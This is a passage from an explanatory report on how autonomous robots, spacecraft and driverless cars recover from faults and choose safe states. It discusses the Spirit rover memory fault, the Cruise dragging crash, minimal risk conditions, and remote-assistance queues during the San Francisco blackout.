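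In 46 of Opus's 52 wrong answers, the measurements it had chosen were enough to identify the true cause. Opus seems to have been unable to predict accurately how each possible cause would affect the measurements. When Dan gave four models the same measurements of each faulty robot, they were right in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When he also gave them the simulator's output for every possible cause, they were right in 89 to 94. A simple text comparison using that output also solved all 94, so most of the improvement came from the simulator. In the field, a simulator would help less if it didn't match the real robot or if the true cause wasn't among those it simulated.

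### From a retry to new software

Because alarms and diagnoses are often wrong, it makes sense for a robot to start with the least intrusive response. Retrying usually takes the least effort. Bohne and Kisliuk were surprised to find that waiting briefly, moving slightly or repeating the task often worked. The same action can succeed the second time because the robot's surroundings change.

The STRANDS project has the most detailed record of this, though it is now about a decade old. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, ran indoor robots in offices in England and a care home in Vienna. If a robot failed to reach its next waypoint, it went through a list of recovery actions. The team counted how often these worked in 2015:

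| Failure | Response | Successful attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask people nearby to push the robot free | 177 of 325 | 54% |
| No valid path | Wait and retry, reverse along the previous path, ask for help | 707 of 1,700 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Command higher motor speeds | 16 of 263 | 6% |

These shares count attempts, so they understate how often the robots got free. A robot that failed four times and then escaped would add four failures and one success. But many of the successes depended on someone walking past. Retrying also has limits, since more speed rarely solved the problem on carpet.

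Over four deployments in 2014 and 2015, the robots made 43 continuous runs totalling 104 days, an average of about 58 hours each. The longest run in 2014 lasted seven days. In 2015, after the team had made the software more robust, one run lasted 28 days. It ended because the motors stopped responding to commands, and none of the recovery actions could fix the problem. Even in 2015, the robots spent only about half of their permitted working time on tasks.

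If retrying fails, the robot can switch to a spare part or a second copy of a program, provided the replacement doesn't share the fault. It can also replan. The STRANDS robots, for example, recorded which routes had failed and when, and then favoured routes that were more likely to work.

A restart clears stuck programs and corrupted working memory. It also erases useful information, such as the robot's position, and the robot can do nothing else while it restarts.

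If the fault remains, the robot may have to run with reduced function. Masti, Grande and colleagues (2026) point out that actuator faults ended 11 of the 205 glider missions that Brito and colleagues surveyed, and that only one actuator failed at a time. Control software that can steer with one failed actuator might have saved some of those missions.

A remote software update is the most intrusive recovery step, because a faulty update can disable the program that would receive the next one. If the update also fails, the robot needs to enter a safe state and will probably need help from people.

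### Spirit's memory fault

The Mars rover Spirit went through most of these steps in 2004. On 21 January, 17 days after landing, its signal cut out 14 minutes early. The operations team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra. Later that day, the rover answered some commands with a simple tone but sent no data.

The fault was in how the rover managed its files. Spirit stored data in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Whenever the computer started, a commercial software library built an index of these files in working memory. Deleting a file freed space in the flash memory but not in the index, so the index never shrank. Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One allowed the index to take all the free working memory. The other caused any program that requested memory when none was left to stop silently instead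 of receiving an error.

Spirit's fault detection worked as designed. A health monitor found the stopped program and restarted the computer. That would have cleared a fault in working memory, but the cause of this one was in the flash memory, whose contents survive a restart. The computer rebuilt the index, ran out of memory, and stopped the next program that tried to create a file, so the monitor restarted the computer again. The computer alternated between two copies of its software, but this didn't help because both read the same files. It restarted more than 130 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

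After each restart, the software had no record of where the main antenna was pointing, so the next session that used this antenna failed. Spirit then reduced the rate at which it accepted commands to about 8 bits a second. The rover also could not turn itself off at night because the stopped program had locked the file system, and the shutdown procedure waited indefinitely for the lock. The electronics stayed on and drained the batteries until a protective circuit disconnected the batteries before dawn on 24 January.

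The engineers had to find the cause with very little data. In one session, an orbiter picked up 2 minutes and 20 seconds of filler signal, which showed that the radio was on but had nothing to send. Two different radio systems had failed, so a badly pointed antenna could not explain everything. The software waited 15 minutes, 15 minutes and then an hour between restarts to give people on Earth time to intervene. One session happened to fall within the hour-long wait and ran to the end. The engineers learned of the restarts from its data, and the lack of any stored data suggested a problem with the flash memory.

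On 24 January the team commanded the rover into what it called crippled mode, in which the software ignores the flash memory and creates a small, empty file system in working memory. This stopped the restarts. The team then told the rover to shut down for 24 hours and requested a tone, and the lack of a reply showed that the shutdown had worked. Crippled mode ended whenever the power went off, so the engineers had to resend the command every morning. They later deleted old files from the flight to Mars, erased the flash memory in small portions, and rebuilt the file system. The rover resumed science on its 33rd Martian day, 15 days after the fault appeared.

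New software in April removed deleted files from the index, put a time limit on the shutdown procedure, and used the rover's alarm clock as a second watchdog that cut the power if a shutdown stalled. It also switched to crippled mode automatically after several restarts, so that Spirit would not keep repeating a remedy that had failed. The engineers chose not to cap the memory available to the index because testing the change would have taken too long for a rover with a limited life, although Reeves and Neilson say that, in hindsight, a cap was the correct design.

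A test on Earth before the landing had shown free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed that data in time. Spirit still had computer trouble after the update. NASA JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events* describes new restarts and failures to save data in 2009. Engineers had not established whether the restarts and the failures to save data were connected.

### Can AI planners handle unforeseen faults?

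In a 2026 paper, Thierauf and Scheutz propose a framework for robots to reason about unexpected disturbances instead of relying on fixed responses. They distinguish disturbances by whether they are temporary, harmful, predictable, detectable, avoidable and possible to mitigate. For example, an underwater robot that temporarily loses communication can wait or keep moving until it leaves the affected area. The paper doesn't test the framework on a robot.

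Other researchers claim that language models can already do this. The strongest field evidence comes from *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In a lake trial, a vehicle with a faulty lower rudder began to stray from its route. A language model widened the turning radius from 4 to 12 metres and halved the speed to 1 knot. A separate program checked that the new plan was physically possible, and the vehicle completed its mission.

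The trial shows that a language model can choose a sensible response to a foreseen fault without a hand-written rule. It doesn't establish the team's claim that the model can handle faults nobody anticipated. The designers had clearly foreseen a rudder fault, since the vehicle's software has a variable that records whether the rudder is healthy, and the checking program calculates a minimum turning radius for a degraded rudder. A harder test would use a fault that has no variable in the software and no corresponding check.

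Experiments with robot arms suggest detecting failures is a major obstacle to recovery. *RESETTLE* (2026) shows seven failed attempts in which the monitor never triggered a recovery, including one where the gripper was badly placed to pull a drawer. In another attempt, recovery began only after the arm had moved on from an object it had lost. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't give a failure rate. In *FastHarness* (2026), a robot dropped a bottle, picked it up again and finished with a perfect score. But in a clothes-folding task, the system reviewed the robot's progress 20 times without starting a recovery, and the task failed.

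Several newer systems supplement a planner with other ways to recover. *DiMuRe* (2026) chooses between reusing the existing program, applying a predefined recovery skill, and asking a model for a new plan. In development tests, it completed more tasks than the original program. In *Recova* (2026), when the robot has no suitable recovery, a person demonstrates one and the robot learns from it. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot, 2025) also combines AI with human expertise for unforeseen anomalies. Relying on human help is reasonable where people can respond, but it is of little use to a robot that is out of contact under an ice shelf.

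A repair that appears successful can still leave a fault behind. When Opus could see and edit the code in Dan's experiment, its repairs passed every hidden test in 98 of 100 tasks. Dan analysed in detail 50 tasks into which he had injected two faults, and only 17 of the 49 successful repairs removed both. The remaining faults caused test failures only when the other fault was also present. Many were settings whose correct value the documentation didn't give, so Opus could not always have known what to restore. Spirit had a similar hidden fault in its shutdown procedure, which had no time limit. This did no harm until another program stopped while holding the lock.

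## Choosing a safe state when the fault cannot be repaired

When retries, spare parts and restarts have all failed, the robot has to choose a safe state. Stopping is one option, but some robots can't stop. A spacecraft, for example, keeps moving whatever its computer does, so its safe state is one that maintains power, a tolerable temperature and contact with Earth.

### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

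Most spacecraft from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have a general-purpose *safe mode*, which Morgan describes in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. The computer drops its current commands, switches off inessential equipment, turns the craft to an angle that keeps temperatures acceptable, and changes to a low-gain antenna. This antenna carries little data but works over a wide angle, so contact can continue even if the craft points slightly the wrong way. The craft then waits for people to find the cause. None of these steps depends on identifying the fault, so safe mode is useful even after a fault nobody foresaw.

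Waiting for instructions is safe only if the fault develops slowly. Signals from Cassini, which orbited Saturn, took well over an hour to reach Earth. Morgan gives the example of a valve that fails to close after pressurizing the craft's tanks. The pressure could become catastrophic before the first measurement reached Earth, so the onboard software had to deal with it. JPL generally reserves automatic responses for faults like this and leaves the rest to people.

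Safe mode is also the wrong choice during an event that happens only once, such as the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit around Saturn. If the spacecraft misses the burn and flies past the planet, the mission fails even if the craft is undamaged. JPL's designers therefore rank completing these events above the safety of the craft.

Waiting for instructions doesn't help if the spacecraft can't receive them. The computer can't easily detect this problem, because a broken receiver produces the same silence as a week when Earth sends no commands. The usual solution is a *command-loss timer*, which counts down from a preset value, usually several days, and restarts whenever a command arrives, since each command shows that the spacecraft can still receive. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the silence itself as a fault.

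If Cassini went too long without hearing a command, it entered safe mode and waited 15 hours so that the team could try to reach it in its new state. If no command arrived, it began swapping radio equipment for spares, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes. Finally, it switched to its second main computer and started again. JPL normally limits how often a fault response can run, so that a false alarm can't trigger it forever, but this one repeated until a command got through. It had a better chance of working than Spirit's 130 restarts because Cassini tried different equipment each time, while Spirit kept returning to the same files.

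The timer can also run out on a healthy spacecraft, for example if an antenna on Earth is out of service for long enough. That might mean losing a few days of observations, but ignoring a real receiver failure could mean losing the mission, so some false alarms are worth accepting. The timer has to be longer than the ordinary gaps between commands, which for a drone might be a few seconds. For Ran under the ice, silence was normal, so it was little evidence of a fault.

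### Surfacing, hovering and pulling over

An underwater vehicle that drops its ballast weight in open water usually rises to the surface, where it can report its position by satellite, but it may drift a long way before a ship collects it. It can't pick the weight up again, so dropping it on a false alarm ends the dive.

Under an ice shelf, the same action would leave the vehicle trapped against the ice, possibly too buoyant to dive away. Turning back along a known route is usually better, but it requires working propulsion and navigation, either of which may have failed.

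A drone that loses its link can typically hover in case the link returns, fly back to its starting point, or land where it is. Hovering drains the battery, a crane may stand in the return path, and an immediate landing may put the drone on a road. The drone also loses the option to return before it loses the option to land. Suppose it is 2.4 kilometres from its starting point with five minutes of charge left. At 10 metres a second, the return flight takes four minutes, so the drone can hover for at most one minute before leaving. If it waits longer, it can only land nearby.

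Whatever cuts the radio link can also rule out a fallback option. Jamming may disable satellite positioning along with the link, and the drone may then be unable to find its way home. A plan designed only for a lost link would not cover this common-cause failure.

A driverless car has a wider choice. The 2024 filing in which Cruise (2024), at that time General Motors' driverless-taxi company, gave California's utilities commission two outside reports on a crash also lists the five degraded states its cars could enter:

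| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless malfunction | Continue until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return to base |
| DS3 | Malfunction that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Main driving system partly lost | Slow gradually on a secondary system and steer clear of junctions and similar places |
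| DS5 | Main driving system entirely lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

A stop in the lane comes last because it demands the least of the car. This order makes sense, but it is based only on the car's condition, not its surroundings. Stopping quickly in the lane does little harm on an empty street but could be disastrous on a railway crossing.

### The action with the lowest expected cost

A more general rule takes the surroundings into account. The designers list the situations the robot might be in, estimate how likely each one is, and have the robot choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

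expected cost of an action = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × cost of the action in that situation)

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car has hit something and stopped in its lane. Staying there blocks traffic, which counts as a harm of 1. Pulling over causes a harm of 0 if the road beneath the car is clear and 1,000 if a person is under it. If p is the probability that someone is there, the expected harm of pulling over is 1,000p, so staying put is better when p is above 0.1%. The car should therefore stay where it is even if there is a 99.8% chance that nobody is underneath.

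This threshold is the harm from stopping divided by the harm from dragging someone, so it changes with the circumstances. If the stopped car blocks an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco blackout, the harm from stopping might be 50 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 5%. The rule doesn't provide these values, and a company that hears constant complaints about blocked lanes may be tempted to set the harm from stopping too high.

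The car could also ask a person to look through its cameras before it moves. Suppose the delay costs 0.1 and the person always gives the right answer. The car then stays if someone is underneath and pulls over if not:

| Action | Cost if a person is underneath | Cost if nobody is | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pull over at once | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000p |
| Ask, then decide | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + p |

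Asking is the best choice when p is between about 0.01% and 90%, which covers nearly every case of real doubt. With a less reliable helper, who misses one trapped person in 20, asking is best only until p reaches about 1.8%. Above that, the car should stay put whatever the helper reports.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

After every collision, the software in Cruise's cars had to determine whether to pull over or stay still. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it was designed to minimise both "safety risks and other disruption", and its response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

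On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour and threw her into the next lane. An empty Cruise taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. California later suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

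Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had tracked the woman reliably until shortly after the Nissan hit her, and then only intermittently. By the last quarter of a second, it was reacting to an unidentified object in its path. It started to brake and hit her at 30 kilometres an hour. Exponent thought this first impact might have been unavoidable. But it also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

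The software next had to identify which part of the car had made contact, using the positions of tracked objects just beforehand. Most of the woman's body was hidden from the lidar (the car's laser rangefinders), which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it had to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software classified the position as unacceptable. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second and then drove off, reaching 12 kilometres an hour with the woman underneath.

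The car stopped because of a check on its wheels. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it came to rest three seconds later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

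Exponent concluded that the root cause of the movement was the vehicle's misidentification of the impact location, and that the map error contributed. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. This seems to mean that the system worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and not driven on without investigating.

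*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that the car in essence forgot the pedestrian. This account and Exponent's review differ less than they seem to. Exponent denies that failing to recognise her as a pedestrian affected what the car did afterwards, because the software treated any struck object other than a vehicle as a possible person. But the software lacked her position, and there is a strong reason to keep a car still when it has just hit a possible person whose location is unknown.

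The expected-cost rule leads to the same conclusion. Cruise's software chose one description of the impact and acted on it without accounting for the chance that it was wrong. Suppose the software had assigned a 99% probability to a side impact and 1% to a frontal one, and that one in ten frontal impacts leaves a person under the car. The chance that someone was underneath would be 0.1%, which already meets the threshold in the invented case. The real chance was almost certainly much higher, since the car had run over something at 30 kilometres an hour and then lost track of it.

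Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate helps in deciding how urgently to fix the fleet. Once a collision has happened, however, the decision whether to move should depend on the probability that someone is under the car, given what its sensors have just recorded, and not on how rare such collisions are. Cruise changed the collision-detection system in a software update and said an updated car would have remained stationary in this crash.

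Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over, so even a short wait would have given them a chance to intervene. He speculates that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged a design that moved the car too soon.

His argument is convincing, but the staff might not have prevented the dragging just by looking. One of them saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the remote centre described the crash as a minor collision. This makes the unreliable helper in the invented case more realistic than the perfect one. After hitting what may be a person, the car would be safer staying still until somebody at the scene has checked underneath. Emergency crews arrived after eight minutes and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

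### Handing control to a simpler program

A rule like "do not move after hitting a possible person" is short, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the software that drives the car. *Runtime assurance* applies this idea to control in general. A complex controller, which may include a neural network that nobody can fully verify, runs the robot most of the time. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller if the robot is about to leave the conditions in which that controller could still keep it safe.

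Suppose a robot travels at 5 metres a second and its simple controller can only brake in a straight line. If it slows by 2.5 metres a second every second, it needs 5 metres to stop. Switching controllers takes 0.2 seconds, which adds another metre. The monitor must therefore hand over control when an obstacle is 6 metres away, whatever the complex controller is planning. The main attraction of this method is that engineers can prove the robot will stop in time without knowing how the complex controller works.

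The proof depends on its assumptions. If the ground is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the same robot needs 11 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 metres a second. A switching distance of 11 metres would cover wet ground, but the simple controller would then often take over unnecessarily on dry ground. Any monitor involves the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

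Runtime assurance also can't correct for what the sensors miss. If the monitor and the complex controller rely on the same lidar, an object hidden from one is hidden from both. In the Cruise crash, a verified controller would have carried out the pullover exactly as instructed and still dragged the woman, because the instructions were wrong for the situation. A rule to stay still after any impact with a possible person would have worked better because it would not have depended on her position, which the car got wrong.

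The simple controller also needs a safe state that it can reach. Braking is often enough for a slow ground robot. A drone over a crowd or a submarine deep under an ice shelf may have no simple manoeuvre that ends safely from every position. The monitor then has to intervene much earlier, for example by preventing the drone from flying over the crowd.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes the minimal risk condition for road vehicles as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over and, if necessary, bring the car to this condition. At level 4, usually associated with driverless taxis, the system must be able to do this without help.

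Despite its name, a minimal risk condition has to reduce risk but need not minimise it, as Koopman points out. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car that stops safely in front of a fire station's exit could satisfy it. The definition in *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, includes a collision "or other loss", which might cover a delayed fire engine.

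J3016 also does not specify where a vehicle must stop. A level 4 car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes, or return to its base, depending on the failure and the conditions. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, objects to this in a 2022 post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can manage, he argues, every system that can stop will achieve it. A car that always stops in its lane when the human driver fails to respond would then count as level 4, although such a car has long been the standard example of level 3.

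Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can do with its driving system in its present state. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system should achieve given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road. He illustrates the difference with three cases:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car can't reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition.
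- A blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. Stopping in the lane is again both.
- A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the car can't tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is the attainable condition, but the expected one is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

The minimum standard follows from this distinction. The car should stop outside an active lane unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. Smith accepts that a system will sometimes fall short without necessarily being a bad system, but he wants each shortfall to count as a failure. He also concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

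J3016 gives Smith some support. One of its notes says that a level 3 system might reach a minimal risk condition when there is a clear shoulder but not when there is no shoulder. That only makes sense if stopping in the lane doesn't count as a minimal risk condition. But the note on level 4 explicitly allows a stop in the current path.

The argument for giving developers discretion is that the right way to stop depends on the situation. In Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might do best to halt immediately. A fixed preference for leaving the lane could also encourage the behaviour that injured the woman in San Francisco. If regulators count every stop in a lane as a failure, companies have a reason to make their cars move even when it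 is unclear what is around them.

Smith's proposal is largely unaffected by this objection, because it is a standard for judging the system and doesn't require a damaged car to always head for the shoulder. He would still want the blinded car in the deer example to stop where it is. In the Cruise crash, the person under the car is presumably a feature of the road environment that prevents a move, so staying put would have met his standard. The incentive problem remains, though, and a regulator who adopted the standard would have to treat a cautious stop in the lane as a much smaller failure than a blind move out of it.

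After the San Francisco blackout, Smith returned to the subject in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writing that a car is arguably level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not pause. This would be awkward for any company with no driver in the car, since level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over.

The 2021 edition of J3016 has no such minimum. Smith wrote after the blackout that he had been pushing for one for four years, and that the term might soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which he considers unfortunate. The new name would at least not imply that the risk is as low as possible, but it wouldn't settle where a car may stop. iTeh Standards (2024) lists a separate international standard, ISO 23793-1, for minimal risk manoeuvres, the movements that bring a car to the condition. In December 2025 an industry consortium published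 SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. Its guidance on terminology can help companies and regulators describe a stop more precisely, but it doesn't give them a shared rule for judging whether the stop was good enough.

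## Asking people for help from a distance

A robot that has stopped safely may still need a person's judgement before it can go on. *Remote assistance* is advice or permission from a distant person while the robot keeps control of its own movement. In *remote driving*, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates, which requires a much faster connection. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a remote driver watching video with that delay sees the car about 4 metres behind its true position. The same delay hardly matters when a person is only telling a stationary car whether a road is closed.

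Some companies do not keep remote advice and remote driving fully separate. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with driverless vehicles in the United States about their remote staff. The truck company Aurora replied that its staff can only advise (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla said its staff may, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road by driving it forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, although Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

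### One request, step by step

A robot sends a request for help when its software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars may send one as an extra check even when they could proceed. A car from Motional, another driverless-taxi company, stops and sends a description of the scene and a plan for getting past it.

The request then goes into a queue, and Waymo's system assigns it to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Questions range from simple ones, such as whether the seats are clean, to hard ones, such as how to get around an obstacle. The assistant approves the car's plan, suggests another or answers the question. Waymo says an answer arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve most requests themselves before then.

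Before acting on the advice, the car checks it against what its sensors detect. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the car moves on, the assistant returns to the pool and takes a request from another vehicle.

### What seven companies disclosed

The companies' replies formed the basis of the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report and the letters give these details:

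| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Training and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Courses, shadowing and tests; 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 | Simulation, then supervised work with live vehicles; shifts under 8 hours |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | About 60 days of training |
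| Nuro | United States | 200 | Few details given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Classroom, driving and simulated cases; 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | A certificate for each type of request, renewed every six months; 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | Training to California's rules |

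Waymo is the only company in the report from Markey's office that has remote assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this an unnecessary risk. That may be right, but the report contains no evidence that these assistants make more mistakes than their American colleagues.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell. Only Waymo gave the number of assistants on duty, about 70. It listed its ratio of assistants to vehicles as a trade secret, although the same letter gives the number of each. Waymo and May Mobility also treated as confidential any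 crashes or near misses to which remote assistance had contributed. Tesla left that question out of its reply, and Motional said it had had none.

Markey's office pays a lot of attention to delay but concedes that no research has established how much delay would make remote advice dangerous. The missing figure for how often vehicles request help is probably more important. With it and the average time an answer takes, outsiders could estimate when a company's assistants would fall behind. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate.

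### How a queue overflows

How often vehicles ask for help matters a lot. A hypothetical company has 1,000 vehicles on the road and 70 assistants, and each answer takes one minute. If a vehicle drives for 30 minutes on average between requests, it spends one minute in every 31 getting an answer. About 1,000 / 31 = 32 assistants are then busy at any moment, and more than half are free.

Now suppose conditions change and each vehicle sends a request after only 6 minutes of driving. Answering them all promptly would take 1,000 / 7, or about 143 assistants. The 70 on duty can answer only 70 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It grows until so many vehicles are waiting that the rest produce only 70 requests a minute:

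vehicles driving / 6 = 70, so vehicles driving = 420

The other 580 vehicles stand still. Of these, 70 are receiving an answer and 510 are waiting about seven minutes for their turn. Requests became five times as frequent, but the number of stationary vehicles rose about 18-fold, from 32 to 580. More than 500 vehicles would be standing still within 15 minutes of the change.

The company could double its staff or halve the requests. Either would reduce the number of stationary vehicles to about 160, but changing the software to reduce requests is usually quicker than hiring. The company could also withdraw 510 vehicles. The remaining 490 would keep all 70 assistants busy with almost no queue, and 420 would still be driving, as many as before. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer taxis available if necessary. Withdrawing vehicles works whatever caused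 the surge, provided the company acts before they get stuck.

The calculation so far assumes that a waiting vehicle loses only its own time. On a street, it may also block a lane, and a robotaxi stuck behind it may send its own request. Answering the car behind is useless until the car in front moves. If every second answer goes to a car that can't use it and has to ask again, the 70 assistants clear only 35 requests a minute, and about 790 vehicles stand still. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the San Francisco blackout. He notes that someone may have to release them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

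### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon. Waymo told the state commission that its cars treated dark junctions as four-way stops and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back, but only because its own buildings had lost power. The surge of requests for confirmation began at about 5 p.m., 55 minutes before Waymo suspended the service.

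Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The company had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. This fits the calculation above, because a check that causes almost no trouble while requests are rare can bring a fleet to a stop once they are common.

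Waymo's cars are supposed to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. On 20 December most cars presumably still had contact but got late answers, which would not trigger that fallback. Waymo told the commission that cars in this situation wait until an assistant responds.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference with the commission on 9 January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo claimed then that its data on the stops were confidential, but released the total three weeks later.

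At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the mayor had to contact the company's executives himself, and he got through almost immediately. The SFCTA counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed the ambulance, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. A deputy fire chief described a Waymo that encroached on an emergency scene until a firefighter left his work to deal with it (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

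The city and Waymo disagree about how much of this work the city did. Carroll said city crews moved many of the cars, while Waymo knew of two that first responders had moved. The city's total is probably incomplete. Waymo's may be too, because the company was unlikely to hear of every case when it couldn't answer its hotline.

Waymo's staff took responsibility for the poor communication. They said the company had not stopped the service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Finishing the trips was reasonable, but an operator that relies on someone else's forecast also needs its own limit, such as a queue length at which it stops accepting new trips.

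Smith, an outside expert, speculated within days that wireless communications had failed, that the cars had rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo had managed its queue badly. Waymo's later account makes a general communications failure unlikely, since the assistants received the surge of requests. Nobody outside the company can tell how often the cars rejected advice. Bad queue management remains plausible, and Waymo has since introduced a system for ranking operational problems by urgency.

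In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, but it slightly understates the software's role, because its designers had chosen to make cars wait for permission at junctions they could usually cross without it. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

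Most of Waymo's changes since then reduce the number of requests. Staff now receive an alert when questions about dark traffic lights spike. They can also mark a region as blacked out, and a Waymo manager told the hearing that cars there no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights. The company has given its hotline staff more training, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a promise to keep a line open to the city during large events. Waymo would not tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

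Reducing requests is sensible, because the calculation shows how much even halving them helps. It also adds risk, because when a car misjudges a dark junction, a person no longer checks its decision. The new setting only helps in a blackout. An earthquake could lead to thousands of questions about rubble, damaged roads and diverted traffic, and there may be no equivalent setting for those.

### A prompt answer that was wrong

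Answers from remote helpers must be correct as well as fast. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

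An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

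Five of the six vehicles that broke the law were therefore ordinary passenger cars. But the Waymo had stopped correctly, and would probably have stayed stopped if it had not requested remote help.

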